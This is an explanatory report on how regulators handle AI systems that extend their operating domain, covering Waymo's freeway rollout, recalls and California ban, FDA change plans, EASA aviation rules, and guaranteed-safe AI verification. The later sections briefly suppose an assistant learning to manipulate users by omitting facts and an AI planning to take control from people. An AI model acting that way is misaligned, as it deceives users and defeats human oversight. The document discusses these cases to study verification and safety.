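If a vehicle drives 25,000 miles without a failure, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/25,000, or about one failure per 8,300 miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a vehicle would need 1.6 million crash-free miles, 64 times as many, to show that its rate of reported crashes is no higher than that of human drivers. A robotaxi that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have a 63% chance of completing 25,000 miles without a crash.

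The evidence about the new conditions may be even weaker. The rules require miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" but set no separate minimum for the part the company is adding. If 5% of the robotaxi's test miles are in rain, that is only 1,250 miles. Driving them without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one per 420 miles.

The miles are therefore better understood as a minimum amount of experience than as proof of safety. Most of the support has to come from the updated safety case, which must cover five areas:

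- functional safety, meaning protection against faults such as a broken sensor;
- safety of the intended function, which concerns dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that can't pick out a pedestrian in heavy rain;
- artificial intelligence safety;
- cybersecurity;
- operational safety, which covers matters such as the staff and procedures behind the service.

The company can use simulation as well as road tests. For rain, it could stage thousands of encounters on a wet test track, prove the braking distance at lower friction, and show that the vehicle stops when rain exceeds the new limit. Its dry-weather record would support the claims that don't depend on whether it's raining.

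The company also has to certify that its vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the stated ODD. It must describe how they recognise weather that requires them to stop, and how they react. Before deployment, it has to give local authorities the ODD, a list of the roads and the hours of operation.

To approve the application, the DMV must be satisfied that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accidents, injury or death. The rules don't define this risk as a failure rate. Under the rules, the company submits a comprehensive description of the safety case, supported by a description of the evidence, so a reviewer could be working from the company's summary of its tests. The DMV may request more information and consult outside experts. How well the review works will depend on whether the DMV uses these powers to check the most important claims.

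### Shrinking the domain

When full suspension would be excessive, the DMV can restrict a permit. It can reduce the number of vehicles in an area, shorten the hours of operation, or require a human back in the vehicle. It can also narrow the ODD by area, road type or weather.

The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before imposing a restriction, but it can impose one immediately if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

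Local emergency officials can shrink the domain for a few hours. If firefighters close off a street, they can send an electronic message marking the area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

Restricting the ODD helps only if the fault is confined to the conditions the DMV removes. If the robotaxi misjudges wet roads, the DMV can ban it from driving in rain and let its dry-weather service continue. But shrinking the ODD would not help much if an update has made the robotaxi slower to notice cyclists everywhere, and the company would have to withdraw the update or stop driving.

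### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some future changes to a device before the company makes them. The company includes a predetermined change control plan in its submission for the device. It can then make the changes the plan covers without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

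The hospital's scan-reading model could use one to add the second make of scanner. The plan has three parts, shown here with invented figures:

1. The description of modifications states what will change. Here, the company will retrain the model to read scans from the second make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version. It might require 2,000 new scans from five hospitals, detection of at least 95% of abnormal ones, and regressions on no more than 1% of scans from the first make.
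3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, such as lower accuracy on the first make, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The company sets a pass mark before it sees the results, much as the developers Usama and Qadir describe declare in advance which decisions an update may change. The plan needs to state whether the pass mark applies to the observed regression rate or to the 95% upper bound on the true rate. Suppose the company retests 2,000 scans from the first make and finds 15 regressions. The observed rate is 0.75%, which meets the 1% limit, but the upper bound is about 1.2%, which exceeds it.

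A plan can cover only changes that the company can describe in advance, and these generally have to stay within the device's intended use. It could plausibly cover a second make of scanner that supplies the same kind of picture for the same purpose. The company would normally need a new submission to have the model look for a different disease.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart, and its maker used a change control plan to provide for future modifications. In mid-2025, the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, and only a small minority had such a plan. Many of the listed devices predate the 2022 law.

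### Learning assurance in aviation

For conventional aircraft software, engineers write requirements and show that the code meets each one. This method doesn't work for a neural network, which has no lines of code for "recognise a runway". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an addition called learning assurance, in which developers provide evidence about the data and the training process as well as the finished model.

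The process starts with the domain, as Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, explains. EASA uses "operational domain" for the declared operating limits of the whole system, and "operational design domain" for those of the learned component. In driving, both would count as ODDs. The component's ODD also guides developers in choosing, collecting and preparing data, so a wider domain affects every later step. If a company wanted to extend a runway detector from day to night landings, the work would run roughly as follows:

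1. Add night to the system's limits, and work out what this means for the component, such as the range of runway lighting it must handle.
2. Collect night images that represent those conditions, and keep the test images separate from the training images.
3. Retrain the network and check its performance and robustness, by day as well as by night.
4. Install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again, since the installed version may behave slightly differently.
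5. Update the aircraft's safety assessment with the new results.

EASA specifies what these domain definitions must achieve but not how to write them. Werner therefore adapted ISO's driving taxonomy to aircraft and tried it on an open-source collision-avoidance system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that developers still have no further guidance on these definitions.

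EASA's proposed rules are cautious. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that it would initially limit how safety-critical an AI system may be. It would also forbid systems from learning in operation. Developers would retrain them offline, introduce each new version through a controlled, documented process, and monitor it in service. The evidence required would depend on the risk. EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need formal approval, called qualification, if something else fully and independently verifies its output.

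The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argued in Halldale's article that AI should support human decisions and never have even limited operational authority. It also warned that a system outside its ODD may invent an answer without telling the crew. EASA's framework, however, allows systems to act automatically under human oversight, and in its latest guidance EASA anticipates operations with no human present.

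In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) plans to start with lower-risk uses of AI and apply what it learns to more critical ones. The FAA also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change. A fixed model fits existing certification better because engineers can test the same version that will fly. The roadmap is a strategy rather than a rule, so applicants can't show compliance with it.

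### Where the aviation rules stand

Neither the European rules nor the main technical standard was finished by early December 2026.

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for AI that assists or works with people | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA's second proposal | Apply those requirements to each area of aviation | Planned |
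| EASA's AI concept paper, Issue 03 | Guidance on further techniques and advanced automation | Draft published in June 2026; comments closed in August |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development and assurance of machine learning in aeronautical systems | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on its first proposal. The concept paper adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

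SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing the technical standard through a joint committee formed in 2019. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the standard was still unpublished on 2 October, and the target had moved to the end of December. EUROCAE's *WG-114* also lists it as a draft, and schedules supporting information, examples of use and an analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

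Publishing the standard would not by itself certify any aircraft system. Regulators would still have to accept it as a way of meeting their rules, and companies would have to apply it to a particular system. Until then, an applicant has to agree with the regulator on what evidence will be enough. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid surprises late in certification.

### Choosing between the approaches

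California's list makes it easy to see when a company has to apply for a wider domain, but retraining can change a vehicle's behaviour without changing any item on the list. In medicine, a significant change to a device's software can require a new submission even if the device's intended use stays the same, unless an approved plan covers the change. EASA's proposal would put every model update through a controlled process. The medical and aviation rules therefore suit learned systems better, because changes to the software can trigger them. California could fix most of this problem by requiring companies to repeat their tests in the old domain after each significant software update and report any regressions.

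All the regulators expect the company to provide the evidence, but they check it at different times. The California DMV reviews each extension after the company has tested it. Under a change control plan, the FDA reviews the test method beforehand, and the company then judges whether its own update has passed. This saves time, but a vague pass mark would in effect let the company approve its own change. Once a permit is in force in California, the burden of proof shifts to the DMV, which needs grounds to restrict it. After imposing a restriction, the DMV can wait for the company to show that it has fixed the problem.

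California has the clearest way to reverse a mistaken extension, because it can remove one condition and leave the rest of the service running. A medical company could reinstall the old version of its model, but the hospital would then lose the update's corrections as well as the ability to read scans from the second make of scanner. In aviation, regulators can order operators to correct an unsafe system, restrict its use or ground the aircraft.

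A regulator can reverse a mistake only after someone notices it. A crash is usually obvious at once, but a tumour that the model missed may not be found until months later. A company that adds a second make of scanner would therefore have to follow up patients for at least that long before treating a lack of complaints as evidence that the extension was safe.

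## How Waymo's driverless domain grew and was cut back

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has taken one system through most of the steps described so far. It started in a few California towns, expanded for seven years and then added freeways. In November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways, although its overall crash record was good.

### From five towns to most of urban California

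In October 2018 Waymo received California's first permit to test cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The Verge's Hawkins (2018) reported that the company would limit the cars to Mountain View, Sunnyvale, Los Altos, Los Altos Hills and Palo Alto, an area it knew well because its headquarters were there. Waymo said the permit covered streets and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph, by day and night, in fog and light rain. The company took years to use much of what the permit allowed.

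To charge passengers for driverless rides in California, a company needs two approvals. The DMV decides where the cars may drive, and the state's utilities regulator reviews the safety of passengers. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates:

| Area | DMV approval | Approval for paid rides |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 2023 |
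| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| Further parts of northern and southern California | November 2025 | August 2026 |

The last of these was by far the largest, adding the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxi*. It also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, so Waymo widened two attributes of its domain in one application.

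San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and gave a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco as an example. The utilities regulator's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during such disruptions, but ruled the objection itself out of scope because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars drive safely.

### The step onto freeways

Waymo had a strong commercial reason to add freeways. In 2023 a YouTuber raced a Waymo against a Tesla across 21 miles of Phoenix. The Tesla took the freeway and arrived in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo, which avoided freeways, took nearly 55 (Lee, 2025, *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*).

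Employees in Phoenix could take driverless freeway trips from January 2024. *Waymo's highway driving sets stage for wider robotaxi expansion* (Wessling, 2025) reported that employees and guests later rode on freeways in San Francisco and Los Angeles too. Public freeway rides began in all three areas on 12 November 2025 and were available at any hour. Riders who had signed up for new features would get these rides first, according to *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (Insurance Journal, 2025). Waymo later added freeways in Miami and Austin.

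When Waymo (2024) announced the employee trips, it said that before expanding it uses structured tests, simulation and driving on public roads to make sure it understands the new environment and its system's capabilities. In its published safety papers, Waymo treats readiness as a judgement about the remaining risk, and it repeats that judgement for each software release. One of its tests compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled human driver who is always attentive and never impaired. A car that drove through a closed lane without hitting anything could pass that test, so the company also needs to test whether its cars obey closures.

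Letting employees ride first kept the number of trips small, but a change of road type can't be made gradually, and the first employee's car had to handle the same freeway speeds and closures as every later one. Based on the braking figures used for the delivery vehicle, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with about 12 metres from 25 mph. Stopping is also a riskier fallback on a freeway than on a city street.

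### Thirteen entries in spring

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. The main record is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator.

Six of the entries happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise signs closing the ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides across the country.

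According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better maps of planned closures would help with the first problem but not the second, because a car can have the closure on its map and still enter the lane to avoid another hazard.

All 13 entries happened on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the entries were not 13 independent failures.

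In June Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the update on 16 June and finished by 29 June.

According to the recall report, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but press reports put the return in late July. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers, but the sources don't explain the difference.

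Waymo had also cut back its domain that spring because of flooding. On 20 April an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, faster road. It did not yet have a final fix. An operator that defines its domain by weather and streets can remove part of it within hours.

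### The November order

The freeway problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three more cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

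The DMV based its order on two events. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

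On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, but did not change its service on other streets. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV added that they had kept doing so despite the earlier restrictions and corrections.

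To return, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (ODD). The DMV will review that evidence but has given no date for a decision, and its published conditions don't include a failure rate. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures it meets, the 3/n rule would require 3,000 closures without an entry. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and those drives could supply some of the closures.

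Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. This was prudent because Waymo uses the same software in other states, where the DMV has no authority. On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed that update. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy on 30 November.

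It is hard to tell whether the June update helped. The cars made 13 entries in just over five weeks in spring and 11 in just under six weeks in autumn. If they drove far more freeway miles in autumn, the rate per mile fell, but the recall reports don't give the mileage.

### What 271 million miles measured

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

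An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did. The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate in the fourth city, Austin.

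Many of the miles in Waymo's own figure do too. Its cars had covered 127 million miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). That is 47% of the total, and the rest includes trips on ordinary streets and miles driven during the first nationwide pause. Waymo lists its miles by city, so readers can't tell from the list how many were on freeways. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page used human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark.

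An average like this can hide a poor result on freeways. Suppose, for illustration, that freeways supplied 5% of the miles and that human drivers crash equally often on both kinds of road. If Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes on streets and no improvement at all on freeways, the overall reduction would be

0.95 × 86% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 82%.

Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers on freeways too, but the overall figure can't establish it.

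The figure also counts injuries, but Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in October and November, so they would add nothing to its crash rate. Eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that such events are safe. Even if the entries were independent, they can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision in almost one entry in four, so the DMV had good reason to act before anyone was hurt.

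Most importantly, almost all of the 271 million miles were driven on older software than the cars were running when they entered closed lanes in autumn 2026. The mileage data end in June 2026, and the recall update reached the last cars on 29 June.

An update can also add a fault on roads the cars have long driven. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software it had used since August because cars that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) limits the defect to those releases, which suggests that an update introduced it. The fix may not have worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, and that federal investigators opened an inquiry in November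 2026.

### Was the extension ready?

Waymo attributes the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances and has called them largely isolated. It describes the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving environments. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues instead that construction is a daily feature of American freeways, so a service that can't reliably detect cones and closure signs wasn't ready for freeway driving.

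Both descriptions could be accurate, because closures can be common while entries into them are rare. Knowing how many closures the cars met would help to settle the matter. If they met 10,000 in the autumn and entered 11, they failed about once in 900. If they met 500, they failed about once in 45, which would be alarming on any freeway with people working on it. Even the lower rate would need to be compared with how often human drivers enter closed lanes. But the same kind of failure returned after a recall, which is strong evidence that Waymo was wrong in the summer to judge the problem fixed.

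*Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports broader criticism from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reimer warned that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. He also thinks companies should be more open about the remote staff who help the cars, and that companies that want to expand must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. An 82% reduction makes Waymo between five and six times as safe by that measure, and a 95% reduction in serious injuries makes it 20 times as safe. Reimer's standard is about what the public will accept, though, and a higher average level of safety wouldn't have kept the cars out of closed lanes.

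### Aurora's smaller steps

Aurora, which runs driverless freight trucks in Texas, came closer than Waymo to adding conditions one at a time. It began between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, by day and in good weather. It announced night driving that July and a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, that October. If the trucks had started making a new kind of mistake in August, engineers would have suspected night driving first. Aurora also started on freeways, so its first domain already included lane closures at high speed, which Waymo had to add to a system with years of experience on city streets.

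This doesn't show that Aurora's order is safer. By October 2025 its trucks had driven only about 100,000 miles without a driver. Even a perfect record over that distance would rule out only failure rates above about one per 33,000 miles. Waymo's fleet was much larger, so a rare fault was more likely to appear in it.

It is also unclear from Waymo's history whether a longer trial would have prevented the failures. Its employees had been taking freeway trips for 22 months when the public service began, yet the earliest entries described in the June recall report date from April 2026. The fault may have been there all along but too rare for a small trial to find, in which case a longer trial would have helped. Or a later update may have introduced it, and Waymo would have needed to repeat its closure tests after that update.

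## Whether the method can reach general-purpose AI

Waymo's engineers can stage a closed lane and count how often a car drives into it. A general-purpose AI system might both write software and advise patients, and nobody can list all the situations it will encounter, let alone sample them in the right proportions. Some researchers still hope to give such systems strong guarantees. They propose describing the relevant part of the world mathematically and proving that the system's actions are safe according to that description.

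### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bring together several versions of this idea. Each version has three components:

- The world model takes an action that the AI system might choose and gives its possible consequences, with probabilities where the modellers know them.
- The safety specification takes those consequences and gives a verdict on whether they are acceptable. It may set a limit on the probability of harm.
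- The verifier takes the AI system, or one of its outputs, along with the world model and the specification. It gives a proof that the specification holds, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system plans which power stations will run over the next hour. The world model predicts the load on every line for each plausible level of demand. The specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that any line overloads. The verifier checks whether the plan meets that limit, and if it can't show that the plan does, the grid's existing software keeps running the grid. The system that wrote the plan can be completely opaque, because the verifier examines only the plan.

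Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each column below has its own scale, so level 4 in one isn't equivalent to level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
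| 2 | Learned source of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Automated attacks guided by the system's outputs |
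| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | The same search, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
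| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 5 world model suits requirements that don't depend on the surroundings, such as "this program always returns the list in alphabetical order". Engineers can also mix levels by using a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby.

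"World model" also commonly means an AI system's internal representation of the world, as in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026). A learned simulator of that kind reaches only level 1 here if nobody can inspect it.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict what each person will do, but a large set can make the system useless. For example, a household robot that has to allow for a resident stepping in front of it at any moment may never be able to carry a cup of tea out of the kitchen.

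The model can also be wrong. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the grid system takes one step a minute and ε is 1 in 1,000, the guarantee is 90% for 100 minutes but only 37% for 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. A 99% guarantee for a year would need ε to be about 1 in 50 million. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again. This lowers the risk over the year only if each new check uses fresh measurements to correct the model.

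### Starting in bounded settings

Developers can use parts of the table before completing all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues list tasks with simple specifications, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI hardware that works only in a permitted area. They also suggest translating programs from one language to another, with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one.

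In the driving example, the car satisfies a full set of rules in a list of modelled scenarios. If a run-time monitor finds that the model's assumptions no longer hold, a backup takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple directed the programme until 2026. ARIA named electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks as possible early demonstrations. The potential savings were large, since ARIA (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid over 2022/3 at £7 billion.

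The programme began in mid-2024. Its original aim, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (the programme's revised plan of May 2026), was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for a first round of applications and planned a second round of £8.4 million. In 2025 it invited bids for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need.

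ARIA cancelled that grant before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. It then dropped the second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also attributes this change to developers making high-risk AI openly available, contrary to the programme's original hypothesis. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

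The results so far are mostly theory, tools and preparatory work. By August 2026, 7 of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list had closed and the rest were still active. A team from the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. HASH's own account, *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026), also lists open-source tools, including an editor for diagrams of processes that run at the same time. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2025 news* (2025) reports ARIA funding for work on how to use frontier AI safely in self-driving vehicles.

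None of these results is an AI system running a grid or a supply chain under a quantitative guarantee. ARIA stopped much of the original plan before trying it, so the lack of such a system doesn't show that the plan would have failed. In early December 2026, ARIA had not yet announced the teams from its first cybersecurity call. It was also accepting new proposals for software components with machine-checked security proofs, and a separate team will try to break those components.

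Under the revised plan, Ammann wants to start with software, then add hardware and physical systems, and to move from small examples to products that survive updates and attacks. The programme ends in late 2027, so others may have to take most of those steps.

### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a different form of general AI, in which no single agent has to do everything. Developers build many services, each with a bounded task, and together they can do whatever people need. When a new task comes up, other AI services help develop a service for it. A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. For example, a system needs broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but it only has to produce translations.

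In this picture, general ability grows as developers extend AI to new domains. Each new service could have its own requirement, tests and approval, and its failure wouldn't invalidate the evidence for the others. This fits well with the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, who note that safety is often easier to define for a task-specific service than for a general assistant. Dalrymple also credits a later Drexler model that separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

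The part that develops new services is the difficulty, because its domain is as wide as the whole collection's. Approval could also become a bottleneck. If AI produced 100 new services a day and each took a reviewer a day to assess, keeping up would take 100 full-time reviewers. They would be under pressure to approve whole families of services at once, and doing so would weaken the boundaries between tasks.

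### Errors in the world model

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world where harm happens. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

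Living things are even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, or even measure a body well enough to start the calculation. AI may help with the proofs, but Dickson expects it to help much less with the models.

In a reply published with the essay, a reader argues that the proposal asks for something narrower. Engineers can show that a synthesiser never makes smallpox by comparing sequences with a list, without simulating a patient. This is a good answer for listed pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI system that would limit the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that system.

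Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan to take control from people would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is inconclusive, because the system's predictions might come from a network that nobody can audit. The system would also need only one plan that works, whereas a verifier's model has to be right about every plan the system might try.

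Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much to promise. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as part of a portfolio but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a portfolio, but they consider testing alone inadequate for the most dangerous systems.

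Bounded domains have the same problem, as the braking proof did in fog. But engineers can list and monitor the few quantities that proof depends on, and they have no such list for a system that can do almost anything.

Even with an accurate model, a customer needs to know that the proof applies to the system they are using. Dickson notes that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which system is answering. This problem affects narrow chatbots just as much. Ammann treats it as an open problem and mentions cryptographic methods that might help.

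### Harms that resist specification

A developer who wants to prove that an assistant never manipulates its users could limit something measurable, such as the number of emotionally charged words in a reply. But an assistant that gains from persuading people could then learn to do so in calm language, by leaving out important facts. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and link it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Misinformation poses a similar problem. Dickson points out that a real photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

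Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Developers can forbid more than necessary, learn the specification from people's judgements, or have AI systems search for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. But a learned specification is hard to inspect, and people's judgements usually fit more than one rule.

Narrow systems avoid some of this difficulty because they have fewer ways to cause harm. A grid planner that can output only a timetable for power stations has little opportunity to manipulate anyone, so its developers don't have to define manipulation. A health chatbot also has a narrow subject, but it talks to worried people, so its operator would face the same difficulty in defining manipulation as the developer of a general assistant.

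### Safe parts that are unsafe together

Suppose two AI services draw power from a line that can carry 100 megawatts, and each has a proof that it never draws more than 60. Either is safe alone, but together they could overload the line. In this case, an easy remedy is to limit each service to 50 megawatts or have a third component share out the capacity.

The remedy works because somebody knew the line was shared, but services can also interact through things nobody thought to list. For example, to prove that a program never triggers a fault in another company's server, engineers would need a model of that server, including faults its owners haven't found. Dalrymple and colleagues cite methods that split a system into components and work out the contracts between them automatically, but these methods still need a description of the whole system.

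This objection matters most for Drexler's picture, which depends on many services working together. It also applies to narrow systems of the same kind. A collision-avoidance system might be proven to always avoid an aircraft that holds its course. If both aircraft carry the system, neither holds its course, and they could turn into each other.

### Competition from general models

A company that can buy one general model for many jobs may not want to pay for a separate system for each. ARIA's cancelled £18 million grant supports this, since its director expected general models to overtake the specialised work. Some narrow skills may also need broad training, as Michaud and colleagues found with small networks.

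But a general model can still be used in a narrow domain. It can write the grid plan as long as the verifier and the specification are built for grids, and the operator can then switch to a better model without rewriting either. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to take less work over time, because developers could reuse specifications and tools for each new AI system.

A company can still skip the verifier. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes making it illegal to release general AI without quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. Ammann thinks early agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, which suggests that such a law isn't close. The pressure is weaker in aviation and medicine, because a cheap general model would need the same approval as a specialised one.

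### Mathematics as the favourable case

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Mathematicians can check proofs in a similar way with Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from the axioms by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps in the same way whether a professor or an unreliable AI model wrote them.

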